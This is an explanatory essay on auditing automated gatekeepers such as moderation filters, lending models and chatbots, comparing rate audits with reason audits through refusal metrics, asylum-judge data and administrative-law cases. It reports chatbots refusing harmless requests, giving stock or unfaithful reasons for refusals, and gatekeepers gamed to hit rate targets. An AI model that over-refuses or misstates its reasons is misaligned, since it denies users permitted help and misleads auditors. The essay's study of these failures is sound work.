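# Counting decisions or judging reasons: how to audit automated gatekeepers

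## What an audit of an automated gatekeeper can examine

An automated gatekeeper is a system that allows or denies individual cases, or passes them on, with little or no human involvement in most of them. Social media platforms use such systems to screen posts, lenders use them to screen loan applications, and AI companies use them to screen the requests people type to chatbots. Older gatekeepers apply fixed rules or a statistical score. Many newer ones are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and apply a policy written in ordinary prose to each case.

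A woman posts a slur that her own community has reclaimed as a term of affection, and the platform's filter removes the post as hate speech. A bank's scoring model rejects a car loan application, and the bank writes to the applicant that her credit history is too short. Someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot declines because the answer involves toxic gas. In each case, an auditor can examine the decision and some record of a reason, which may be a policy heading, a sentence of explanation, or a reason code (a short standard label the operator records as the ground for the decision).

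The chatbot's response was a refusal, meaning an AI system's decision not to do all or part of what a user asked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted 3,200 responses to harmful prompts into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They classified each response by what it delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. A chatbot can also stop because it lacks the evidence to answer, or because a human official has the final say. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* distinguishes both from refusals on safety grounds, since a single label would hide why the system stopped.

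Escalation means passing a case to a human reviewer, a crisis service, the police or another authority. A platform can queue a post for a moderator, a bank can send a borderline application to an underwriter, and a chatbot company can report a threat to the police. A needless escalation can send police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller, while a missed one can leave a suicidal user without help.

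Auditors can check all this in two basic ways. In a rate audit, they count decisions and compare the proportions across groups, periods or systems. For the bank, they might compare the share of applicants it denies in two neighbourhoods. In a reason audit, they read individual decisions and judge whether the recorded rationale supports them. Here the auditor checks the applicant's file for the length of the credit history, then checks whether the bank's lending policy allows denial for a short history.

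An auditor can assess a chatbot's reasons for refusing only if it gives them, and chatbots do not always do so. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models, 23% included no reason, 70% cited the harm or wrongness of the request, and only 6% cited the model's rules or policy. A reviewer can check a cited rule against the text of the policy, but when the stated reason is "that would be harmful", she first has to guess which rule, if any, it refers to.

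### Outcome, soundness, faithfulness, policy

An auditor can check whether the outcome was right, whether the stated reason was sound, whether that reason actually led to the decision, and whether the policy was good. It is easier than one might expect for some of these to be true and others false.

The outcome is right if the gatekeeper did what the applicable policy requires. A chatbot can err by refusing a request that the policy allows (a false refusal) or by answering one that the policy says to refuse (a missed refusal). Moderation and lending systems can make the same two kinds of error. To count errors, an auditor needs a set of right answers, and Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, points out that the only available standard is what other humans decide. Facebook, for example, has used a panel of three reviewers to grade its first-line moderators. People disagree about hard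 cases even after long deliberation. By Huang's count, at least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the two decades to June 2024. An error count therefore measures how often the gatekeeper disagrees with a chosen reference, which matters a good deal for satire, though hardly at all for spam.

A sound reason is one that, if true, would justify the decision under the applicable policy. Suppose the bank denies an applicant for a short credit history, which its policy allows, but the credit bureau has mixed up two customers and the applicant actually has twenty years of clean repayments. The reason is sound but false, and an auditor who only compares reasons with the policy will pass the decision.

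A faithful reason names what produced the decision. Suppose the applicant's history really is short, but the scoring model gave that no weight and marked her down for her postcode, and separate software then picked "short history" as an acceptable reason code for the letter. That reason would be true and sound, but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu under which a correct argument for an answer need not describe how the model reached it.

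An auditor cannot establish that a stated reason is faithful by reading it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing a reason looks to people. They argue that people can only judge plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to vouch for its explanation would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. To test faithfulness, an auditor has to run experiments, such as a consistency test, which checks whether the rule behind a stated reason also predicts the system's decisions in matched cases. The results may still be unclear because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models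 with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

There are already grounds to doubt the reasons automated gatekeepers give. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) does not take the models' rationales for refusing at face value, because they varied across similar content. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems and general-purpose models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had annotated each use as reclaimed or derogatory. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions to the prompt, the explanations changed more than the decisions did. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the highest-scoring term in the explanations for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*. The decisions also changed, moving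 closer to the annotators' view for some models and further from it for others.

An audit can also examine the policy itself. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, distinguish between whether a model applies a specified criterion and whether anyone should apply that criterion. Two of the systems that Chance and Chang audited show why this matters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a hate category for content that "demeans or dehumanizes people". A post that uses a reclaimed slur affectionately does neither, so flagging it misapplies the policy, and Meta would have to fix the model. Google's ShieldGemma works from a policy that explicitly names racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. Flagging the same post may be a fair reading of that unclear rule, in which case Google would have to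 rewrite it.

### Two gatekeepers with the same refusal rate

Counting outcomes takes the least effort of these checks, but some counts are much more useful than others. Suppose gatekeepers A and B each receive 1,000 requests, of which 100 should be refused under the policy and 900 are harmless.

| | Gatekeeper A | Gatekeeper B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among the 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
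| Refusals among the 900 harmless requests | 10 | 90 |
| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
| True-refusal rate | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| False-refusal rate | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| Youden's J | 0.889 | 0 |

The overall refusal rate cannot distinguish a good gatekeeper from a useless one, because both can have the same rate. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists this figure, under the name "Reject Rate", as a metric that helps measure a language model's robustness and safety.

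Splitting the count by what the requests deserved breaks the tie. The true-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the gatekeeper refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, subtracts the false-refusal rate from the true-refusal rate:

J for A = 90/100 − 10/900 = 0.900 − 0.011 = 0.889

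J for B = 10/100 − 90/900 = 0.100 − 0.100 = 0

*New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* explains that J is 1 for a test that is always correct, 0 for a test with no diagnostic value, and negative for a test that misleads. B scores 0 because it refuses a tenth of the harmful requests and a tenth of the harmless ones, which is about what drawing lots would achieve. A gatekeeper that refuses everything or nothing also scores 0. Refusing nothing does much better on plain accuracy, getting 900 of the 1,000 requests right, or 90%, compared with 82% for B.

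Refusal rates are also misleading for real models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 language models 141 protein-design prompts, in matched sets of three that kept the task constant and varied the biological risk of the target. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20's refusals tracked the level of risk best, with a J of 0.787, but it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. The risk levels came from official lists and database labels, such as the US register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, so J here measures agreement with those classifications, even though a legitimate researcher may well be working on a listed toxin.

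*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) works out the relative weight that J implicitly gives to the two kinds of error. Nobody chooses this weight, which depends on the mix of requests. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, each missed refusal lowers J by 1/100 and each false refusal lowers it by 1/900, so one missed refusal counts as much as nine false ones. That ratio may be far too low for requests about nerve agents and too high for everyday medical questions. With 500 requests of each kind, the two errors would count equally, as Youden wrote that they do in general.

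It seems better to report both rates and describe the harm each error does. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* summarises OR-Bench, a comparison of 25 models in which those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless but sensitive ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878.

### A gatekeeper that matches keywords

Gatekeeper C makes the same decisions as A on these 1,000 requests, but A goes by what the user is asking for, while C refuses any request that contains a word from a list. C's true-refusal rate is 0.900, its false-refusal rate is 0.011 and its J is 0.889. Because the decisions are identical, these figures will match A's even if an auditor breaks them down by month or by user group. Even if A and C were both perfect, with a J of 1, an auditor could not tell them apart from the counts.

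The difference would appear in requests that have not come in yet. C will answer a harmful request reworded to avoid its list, and it will refuse a question about wartime history that contains the word "bomb". An auditor who wrote such requests on purpose could expose C just by counting its answers and refusals. The same count would not expose C in ordinary traffic, where the harmful requests happen to be the ones that contain listed words.

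Zhang and colleagues had four language models judge the same texts under separate criteria, including harmful intent and facilitation (whether the text contains usable instructions or detail). Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the ordinary benchmark labels on 92% of a set of chatbot conversations. But on the texts in that set where intent and facilitation called for different labels, it got both right only 6% of the time. It marked one user's question about which piracy websites to avoid as facilitating harm, apparently because of the word "piracy". The labels for the separate criteria came from another model's scores, which is a weakness, but in a check on 200 texts they matched the majority view of five human annotators 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the criterion.

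### Outcome against reason

Outcomes and reasons can fail independently, so it helps to cross them.

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | The policy and the decision agree | Luck |
| **Wrong outcome** | Faulty policy or missing facts | The gatekeeper misapplied the policy |

Suppose a bank's policy is to deny applicants with two recent defaults. If it denies such an applicant and cites the defaults, the outcome and the reason are both right. If it cites her postcode instead, which the policy does not mention, the outcome is right only by luck. An audit that counts outcomes would score that denial as a success, yet the next applicant from that postcode may have a clean record. If the bank denies that applicant because of the postcode too, the outcome and the reason are both wrong, and an audit of either should catch the error.

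A wrong outcome with a sound reason is perhaps the most useful thing to find, because the problem began before the gatekeeper made its decision. The two defaults may belong to someone else with the same name, so the bank is missing facts. Or they may be real but date from a week when the bank's own payment system was down, and the policy makes no allowance for that. But an auditor who grades outcomes strictly by the policy can never find the policy at fault, since she counts any decision that follows it as right. She needs a reference from outside the policy, such as the community annotators in Chance and Chang's audit.

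The table does not account for faithfulness, so a reviewer who relies on it can misjudge C. Suppose C attaches the same sentence to every refusal: "This request seeks instructions for causing serious harm." For the 90 correct refusals, the sentence is true and sound, so the reviewer files them with the good decisions. For the 10 false refusals, it is sound but untrue, so she files them under missing facts and looks for information that C lacked. She never learns that C used a word list. She may not see C's 10 missed refusals either, since a chatbot that answers has no refusal to explain. Real models may also give stock reasons. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models fell under one reason code, which they consider consistent with a few templates rather than case-by-case reasoning.

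There are three views about which of these checks an audit should rely on. The first is that it should count decisions, because counts are easy to produce and compare and do not depend on how well a system's decisions are explained. The second is that it should judge reasons, as appeal courts do, under a standard of review that sets how much deference the original decision-maker gets. The third is that it should test reasons against behaviour by treating the stated reason as a prediction, altering the case, and checking whether the decision changes accordingly. This would expose C, but it requires repeated access to the running system, which a rejected loan applicant does not usually have.

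## The case for counting decisions

Supporters of rate audits rely mainly on the premise that some faults exist only in aggregate. They also argue that counts are easy to make and compare, and that counting doesn't require trusting the gatekeeper's account of itself.

### Faults that one file cannot show

Suppose a judge rejects an asylum claim because the applicant's account of her arrest changed between interviews. The written decision quotes both versions, and a careful reader finds nothing wrong with it. But the judge in the next courtroom believes nearly everyone with a similar story. If a clerk assigned the case at random, the applicant may have lost because of the assignment, and nobody could discover that by reading the decision.

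Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, makes a similar argument about social media in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She wants regulators to look at the decisions a company makes before anyone posts anything. Regulators tend to picture content moderation as a court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users can appeal. Douek argues that this picture leads them to demand ever more procedural rights for individual users, which produces "accountability theatre" on large platforms.

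In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, she gave examples. A message may look harmless to a reviewer who does not know that a swarm of accounts is harassing the same person. Early in the pandemic, Facebook enforced a ban on mask advertisements and also took down posts by volunteers who were making masks. An appeal might have restored one volunteer's post, but it could not have settled how many volunteers Facebook should block by mistake to stop sellers of counterfeit masks. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) calls enforcing rules at this scale "only ever a matter of probability". If errors are certain, the company has to choose which kind it would rather make, and to do that it needs to know how often it makes each.

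Appeals are a poor guide to those frequencies. Douek told Hendrix that Facebook's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, had received 20 appeals from people whose own content Facebook had removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's content removed. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts, so an auditor who wants an error rate has to draw her own sample.

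Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, had reached much the same view of welfare agencies decades earlier. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) and *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he argued that hearings and appeals cannot by themselves make a mass benefits programme accurate, because many people who lose never appeal and nobody appeals against a benefit received by mistake. Mashaw wanted agencies to sample their own decisions, look for patterns of error, and correct the instructions or training behind them. In a 1972 article, Robert Dixon had already reported large differences among 252 hearing examiners who reviewed denials of US disability benefits: 19 reversed between 66% and 80% of the denials they heard, while 26 reversed between 21% and 30%.

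Douek's critics accept much of this. Kate Klonick, in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that earlier scholars had already described moderation as a system, and that individual decisions are part of that system. She worries that treating the two as alternatives will undo procedural protections that advocates fought hard to win. Her reply seems right as a defence of appeals as a remedy, since a user whose account has vanished needs one whatever the platform's error rate is. But Douek mainly objects to using appeals to measure how well the system works. Douek's argument also doesn't lead directly to published counts, because a platform could report its removal rate every month without telling anyone that it had switched on a new filter.

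### Judges in the same courthouse

Human gatekeepers provide the best evidence that aggregate faults can be very large. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed US asylum decisions at every level, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. Chinese applicants won 7% of the time in Atlanta's immigration court and 76% of the time in Orlando's. The researchers knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, though the gap might have arisen because different kinds of applicant settle in different cities.

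To rule out this explanation, they compared judges within one court, where administrators assigned cases to even out the workload, regardless of merit. They counted a judge as an outlier if her grant rate was more than 50% above or below her court's average. The average in New York was 52%, so an outlier there granted fewer than 26% of claims or more than 78%. They found 9 outliers among 31 judges in New York, 8 among 24 in Miami and 7 among 22 in Los Angeles.

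They then held nationality constant as well, including only judges who had decided at least 50 cases from the country in question.

| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |

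Picking the two extreme judges from each court exaggerates the gap, because judges' rates would differ by chance even if all the judges were alike. The exaggeration is small here. The two Los Angeles judges had decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases. If about 22 judges had each decided that many and all had shared the court's 36% rate, chance would typically have put the highest and lowest about 17 points apart, but the actual gap was 72 points.

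The counts also revealed patterns that no judge would state in a written decision. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for other variables. Judges who had once worked for the immigration service granted claims less often, largely in proportion to how long they had worked there. Under the "effects test" that US regulators long applied to lending, a pattern of results could likewise be evidence of discrimination, whatever reasons the lender gave.

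The gaps have lasted. TRAC, a research project that publishes data on US immigration courts, updates each judge's record every year. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives judges' grant rates over the six years to August 2025, ranging from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures are weaker evidence than the older ones. They mix nationalities, and the national grant rate fell steeply during those six years, so judges in the same court may differ partly because they sat at different times. Still, these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 90 points.

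### How many cases an auditor needs

Counting is cheap partly because the arithmetic tells an auditor when she can stop. Suppose she suspects that a chatbot refuses 14% of the questions it gets from one group of users and 34% of those from another. She accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The standard formula turns those two choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and gives the number of cases she needs from each group:

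n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.34 × 0.66) / (0.34 − 0.14)² ≈ 68

A slightly more careful calculation gives 71, so about 70 cases per group is enough. She could collect them in an afternoon. Smaller differences require far more cases because the gap is squared in the denominator. Telling 14% from 24% takes about 240 cases per group, and telling 14% from 16% takes about 5,000.

The cases have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with a chatbot. Suppose an auditor makes 70 prompts by wording each of seven questions ten ways. If the correlation between answers to different wordings of the same question is 0.5, the usual correction divides 70 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 13 independent cases.

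Auditors need a different calculation when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When there are no errors in the sample, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same bound. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 cases without an error. If she finds one error in those 30,000, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000.

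A script can count refusals with almost no effort, but to count errors, somebody has to decide the right answer in each case. At two minutes a case, a reviewer would need 1,000 hours to review 30,000 cases. An auditor can sometimes avoid this work by comparing rates between groups whose cases should be alike, as the asylum researchers did, because that comparison doesn't require judging any individual claim.

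The same arithmetic applies to auditing reasons. If a reviewer reads 20 decisions and finds every rationale sound, she has shown only that the share of unsound rationales among all decisions is probably below 14%. She may have learned a great deal about those 20 cases, but to draw any conclusion about the rest she has to count how many rationales were sound.

### Counting a chatbot's refusals from outside

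The third premise matters most when the gatekeeper belongs to a company that explains little. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that counts refusals using only ordinary paid access to the companies' models. It covers 421 social issues, of which 401 come from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Its developers matched the issues to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and froze the version of each page. Every two weeks the system asks each chatbot model to repeat the pages and records how many it refuses. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in both English and Chinese. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

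Because the inputs never change, refusal rates can be compared directly. Overall rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On the Chinese sensitive topics, DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. The system also detected GPT-5's lower refusal rate, which OpenAI had announced, and this is some evidence that it can detect unannounced changes.

It found two candidates in the late summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI had announced nothing about abortion. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication that week, but the developers say they can only speculate about a connection.

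The percentages overstate the evidence. GPT-5's jump to 20% came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". If two pages change at random, both will change towards refusal one time in four, and anyone watching 52 categories will see jumps like this fairly often. Language models also vary between runs. GPT-4.1 answered on some dates and refused on others for 173 pages, or 5.6% of the total.

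The developers knew this, so they ran some prompts on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to comply in less obvious ways the other 12. These repeats show that the refusals were stable in September, but not what the model would have done over 100 runs in August. GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, for example, but it refused the page in 75 of the 100 repeats. The developers conclude that abortion refusals probably did increase, which seems fair for GPT-4.1. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker. An auditor who wanted firmer evidence would run every prompt many times in every round, to have a baseline for judging any change.

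AI Watchman also shows that a measured refusal rate depends on what the auditor counts as a refusal. Its developers read the first round of answers, listed phrases such as "I can't repeat", and had the system search for them in later rounds. They did not count answers in which a model replaced or cut part of the text without saying so, and they found that newer models such as GPT-5 do this more. So GPT-5's low refusal rate may partly reflect a change in how it refuses.

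GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. If those shares hold for the overall rates, excluding these refusals leaves refusal rates of about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5, which almost eliminates the difference between the models. But whether to exclude them depends on whether length was the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs because it was supposedly too long, even though it had repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases in the data. An auditor can count refusals without trusting the gatekeeper's explanations, but has to trust them to sort the refusals by stated reason.

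### What a gap leaves open

A gap between two judges' grant rates does not show which judge is right, as Ramji-Nogales and colleagues acknowledge in *Refugee Roulette*. A judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the fair one, while colleagues deny too many applicants. Changes over time present the same problem. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the judges' decisions, decided for applicants in 37% of asylum appeals in 2001 and 13% the next year, after the attorney general had removed several members and cut back its procedures. The researchers found the drop suspicious but could not tell which rate was fairer.

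Despite this objection, a gap between two judges' grant rates can show a minimum amount of error. Suppose two asylum judges with equivalent caseloads grant 5% and 88% of claims, and the law requires the same share of each caseload to succeed. If the correct share is 40%, the first judge must have decided at least 35% of her cases wrongly, and the second at least 48%. Whatever the correct share is, their error rates must add up to at least 83 percentage points, so at least one of them is wrong in more than 41% of cases. This assumes that each case has one right answer. Asylum law leaves room for judgement, especially about whether an applicant is telling the truth, but that would justify the whole gap only if either outcome was acceptable in at least 83% of cases.

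The argument does not work in reverse, because matching denial rates do not show that the decisions are right. If all the judges in a court wrongly denied 94% of claims, comparing their rates would reveal nothing. This is no longer a remote possibility. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports a national grant rate of 5.5% in June 2026. Such consistency may be worse for applicants than the old variation between judges, which at least gave a refugee some chance of being assigned a generous one.

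Differences in caseload are the other standard explanation for a gap, but random assignment can rule them out. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that a judge in San Francisco may deny more claims than a judge in New York because she hears weaker ones, but that judges who draw at random from the same pool should get a similar mix once each has decided enough cases. TRAC sets the minimum at 100 decisions. It also warns that courts increasingly give particular judges specialised dockets, so their cases are no longer a random draw.

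Comparisons over time can also mislead, because both caseloads and judges change. By 2026 the government had fired or lost 279 immigration judges in two years and hired many new ones, so the national denial rate might have risen only because different people were deciding. TRAC therefore followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. Turnover cannot explain that increase, although new policies or a different mix of applicants might.

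The caseload objection is much easier to answer for automated gatekeepers. An auditor can send the same 3,121 pages to two chatbots, or to one chatbot in August and again in September, whereas nobody can send the same refugee before two judges. But she needs access to the system to do this. If she has only the companies' published refusal rates, she faces the same problem as someone comparing Atlanta with Orlando, because the two companies' users may be asking for different things.

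### When the rate becomes a target

Suppose gatekeeper A refuses 100 of its 1,000 requests, 90 correctly and 10 by mistake. A regulator decides that this is too many and orders the operator to cut refusals to 9%. The operator could find and remove the 10 mistakes, which would raise A's J from 0.889 to 0.900. Or it could have A answer 10 of the harmful requests it now refuses, which would lower J to 0.789. Both changes meet the target, and the second may well be easier, since the operator does not have to work out which refusals were mistaken.

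Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas for asylum judges partly because nobody knows the right percentage, and the average for a nationality may itself be too low or too high. They also feared that a quota would lag behind events, and judges would keep granting last year's share of claims from a country where persecution had just become worse. They admitted that their own threshold, a 50% deviation from the average, was somewhat arbitrary.

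A rate can do harm even without a formal quota. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (2026) summarises reporting that officials told newly hired judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances and encouraged them to decide quickly. Judges also have to hear four to six cases a day, up from about three. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, the president has removed judges with high grant rates. A judge who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to grant asylum less often, which she can do without getting any better at recognising refugees. The same judge-by-judge figures that exposed the lottery in 2007 would help an official choose whom to dismiss.

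Publishing both error rates prevents the trick with gatekeeper A, because answering harmful requests would show up as missed refusals, but it makes other tricks possible. If the test cases are public, as AI Watchman's are, a company could train its model to repeat those particular pages and change nothing else. An auditor can guard against that by keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly, though this makes results harder to compare over time.

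The more promising reply is to use the rate to trigger a closer look, without setting a target. Canada's refugee board did this in the late 1990s. When two regional offices' rates for applicants from the same country differed by more than 30 percentage points, the board checked whether its information on the country was up to date and had its members discuss the cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues proposed something similar for the United States. Judges with very high and very low grant rates would talk to each other, and if that did not explain the difference, they would sit on several cases together so that they had to argue out their reasons.

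## The case for judging reasons, as courts do

Judges who sit on a case together have to defend their reasons to each other. Courts impose a similar duty on government officials. Someone who has lost a benefit, a licence or a passport can often ask a court to review the decision. The judge will usually assess whether the official's reasons are sound rather than decide the case again.

Supporters of reason audits want auditors to judge automated gatekeepers by their reasons, as courts do. They argue that people deserve a justification for decisions against them, that a bad reason can reveal a rule that needs correcting, and that a good reason guides later decisions.

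### Why judges do not simply decide again

A legislature that sets up an agency to approve company reorganisations or write car safety standards has chosen the agency's judgement over a court's. Judges would undo that choice if they decided every case afresh. But if they accepted every decision, the agency could act for a bad reason or for none. Judges who review the agency's reasons leave the decision to the agency but make it justify how it decided.

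The US Supreme Court set out the central rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a utility company. While the SEC considered successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the latest plan, those shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud but ordered the managers to surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders could convert theirs into shares in the new company.

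The SEC said it was applying a principle, already established by the courts, that people in positions of trust may not trade in this way. The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle for company directors. By then the SEC had a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience of the process justified a strict rule. The Court thought the SEC might well have had the power to impose a strict rule for those reasons. But the SEC had not given them when it made its decision, and a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so the Court sent the case back.

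By contrast, when one court reviews another, the Supreme Court explained, the appeal court upholds a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because the appeal court can supply the right legal reason itself. It cannot do that when the missing reason is a policy judgement that only the agency has the power to make. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, so agencies face a stricter rule than either legislatures or lower courts.

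This rationale applies only partly to a chatbot. An auditor who works for the company that wrote the policy can ask the company for a better reason, and if there is one, the refusal should stand. But she should still record the original reason as unsound, because she can't use the better one to predict how the chatbot will treat the next request.

English judges are also wary of reasons given after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the council had told a homeless applicant in writing that his homelessness was intentional, but the reasons it gave were inaccurate. It then offered the court wholly different ones. The Court of Appeal refused to admit them and held that the applicant was entitled to have the decision quashed. If an auditor asks a chatbot why it refused a request last week, its answer is much like the council's new reasons, because it too is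 given after the decision. She needs a reason that the operator recorded when the chatbot refused.

### Four ways for a refusal to be arbitrary

A US statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what those words mean in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without their having to buckle up. Officials expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly a kind that people could detach and leave off. The road safety agency dropped the rule because it concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

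The Court listed four faults that would normally make an agency's decision arbitrary, and all four can occur in a chatbot's refusal. Suppose an operator's policy is to refuse instructions for hurting people with chemicals but allow household safety advice. A user who has just started work as a hotel cleaner lists the products on her trolley and asks which ones she must never mix. The chatbot refuses, and the logged reason is "User seeks method for producing toxic gas. User recently arrived from abroad. Refuse under chemical weapons rule."

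| Fault in the *State Farm* list | The cleaner's case |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | The policy does not mention where users come from |
| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | The log ignores the rule that allows safety advice |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | She asked what to avoid, not how to make a gas |
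| Its decision is too implausible to put down to a difference in view or to expertise | The bottles carry the same warnings, so refusing to repeat them keeps a weapon from nobody |

The road safety agency's clearest failure was of the second kind. If detachable belts did not work, the agency could have required airbags, which it still believed to be effective, but its published explanation did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed that this was arbitrary. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it refuses a whole request because part of the answer would be dangerous. It could have told the cleaner which products to keep apart without describing how to produce the gas in quantity.

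The justices split five to four on whether the agency had also dismissed the belts too quickly. In surveys, people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. The agency doubted that these results would hold for all drivers, and the Court accepted that this was for the agency to judge. But the majority found that the agency had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model". Auditors who apply the same list to a chatbot's log are likely to disagree in much the same way.

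The list also needs to be scaled down somewhat for a chatbot, which answers in seconds, while the agency had produced about 60 rulemaking notices over more than a decade. Even the agency did not have to consider every conceivable alternative. A reviewer who demanded a discussion of every possible partial answer would find nearly all refusals arbitrary.

The list still stands, and Pierce (2026) describes it as part of a "demanding" duty to explain, but recent rulings have changed how courts use it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency's reading. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must therefore settle whether the agency had legal authority before asking whether it acted arbitrarily. For a chatbot, that means first checking whether any rule in the policy covers the request,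 since no explanation can justify a refusal that the policy does not permit. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Court moved towards more deference, telling judges to give agencies wide latitude in deciding how far an environmental study must reach.

### A defensible result with bad reasons

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to parents who posed as Canadians and secretly worked for Russian intelligence. He learned the truth at 16, when US authorities arrested them. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, with an exception for the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". In 2014 the official in charge of citizenship records cancelled his certificate because his parents had been employees of Russia. The literal wording of the exception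 covers him, but she did not analyse it in her letter and seems to have relied on a 12-page report by a junior analyst.

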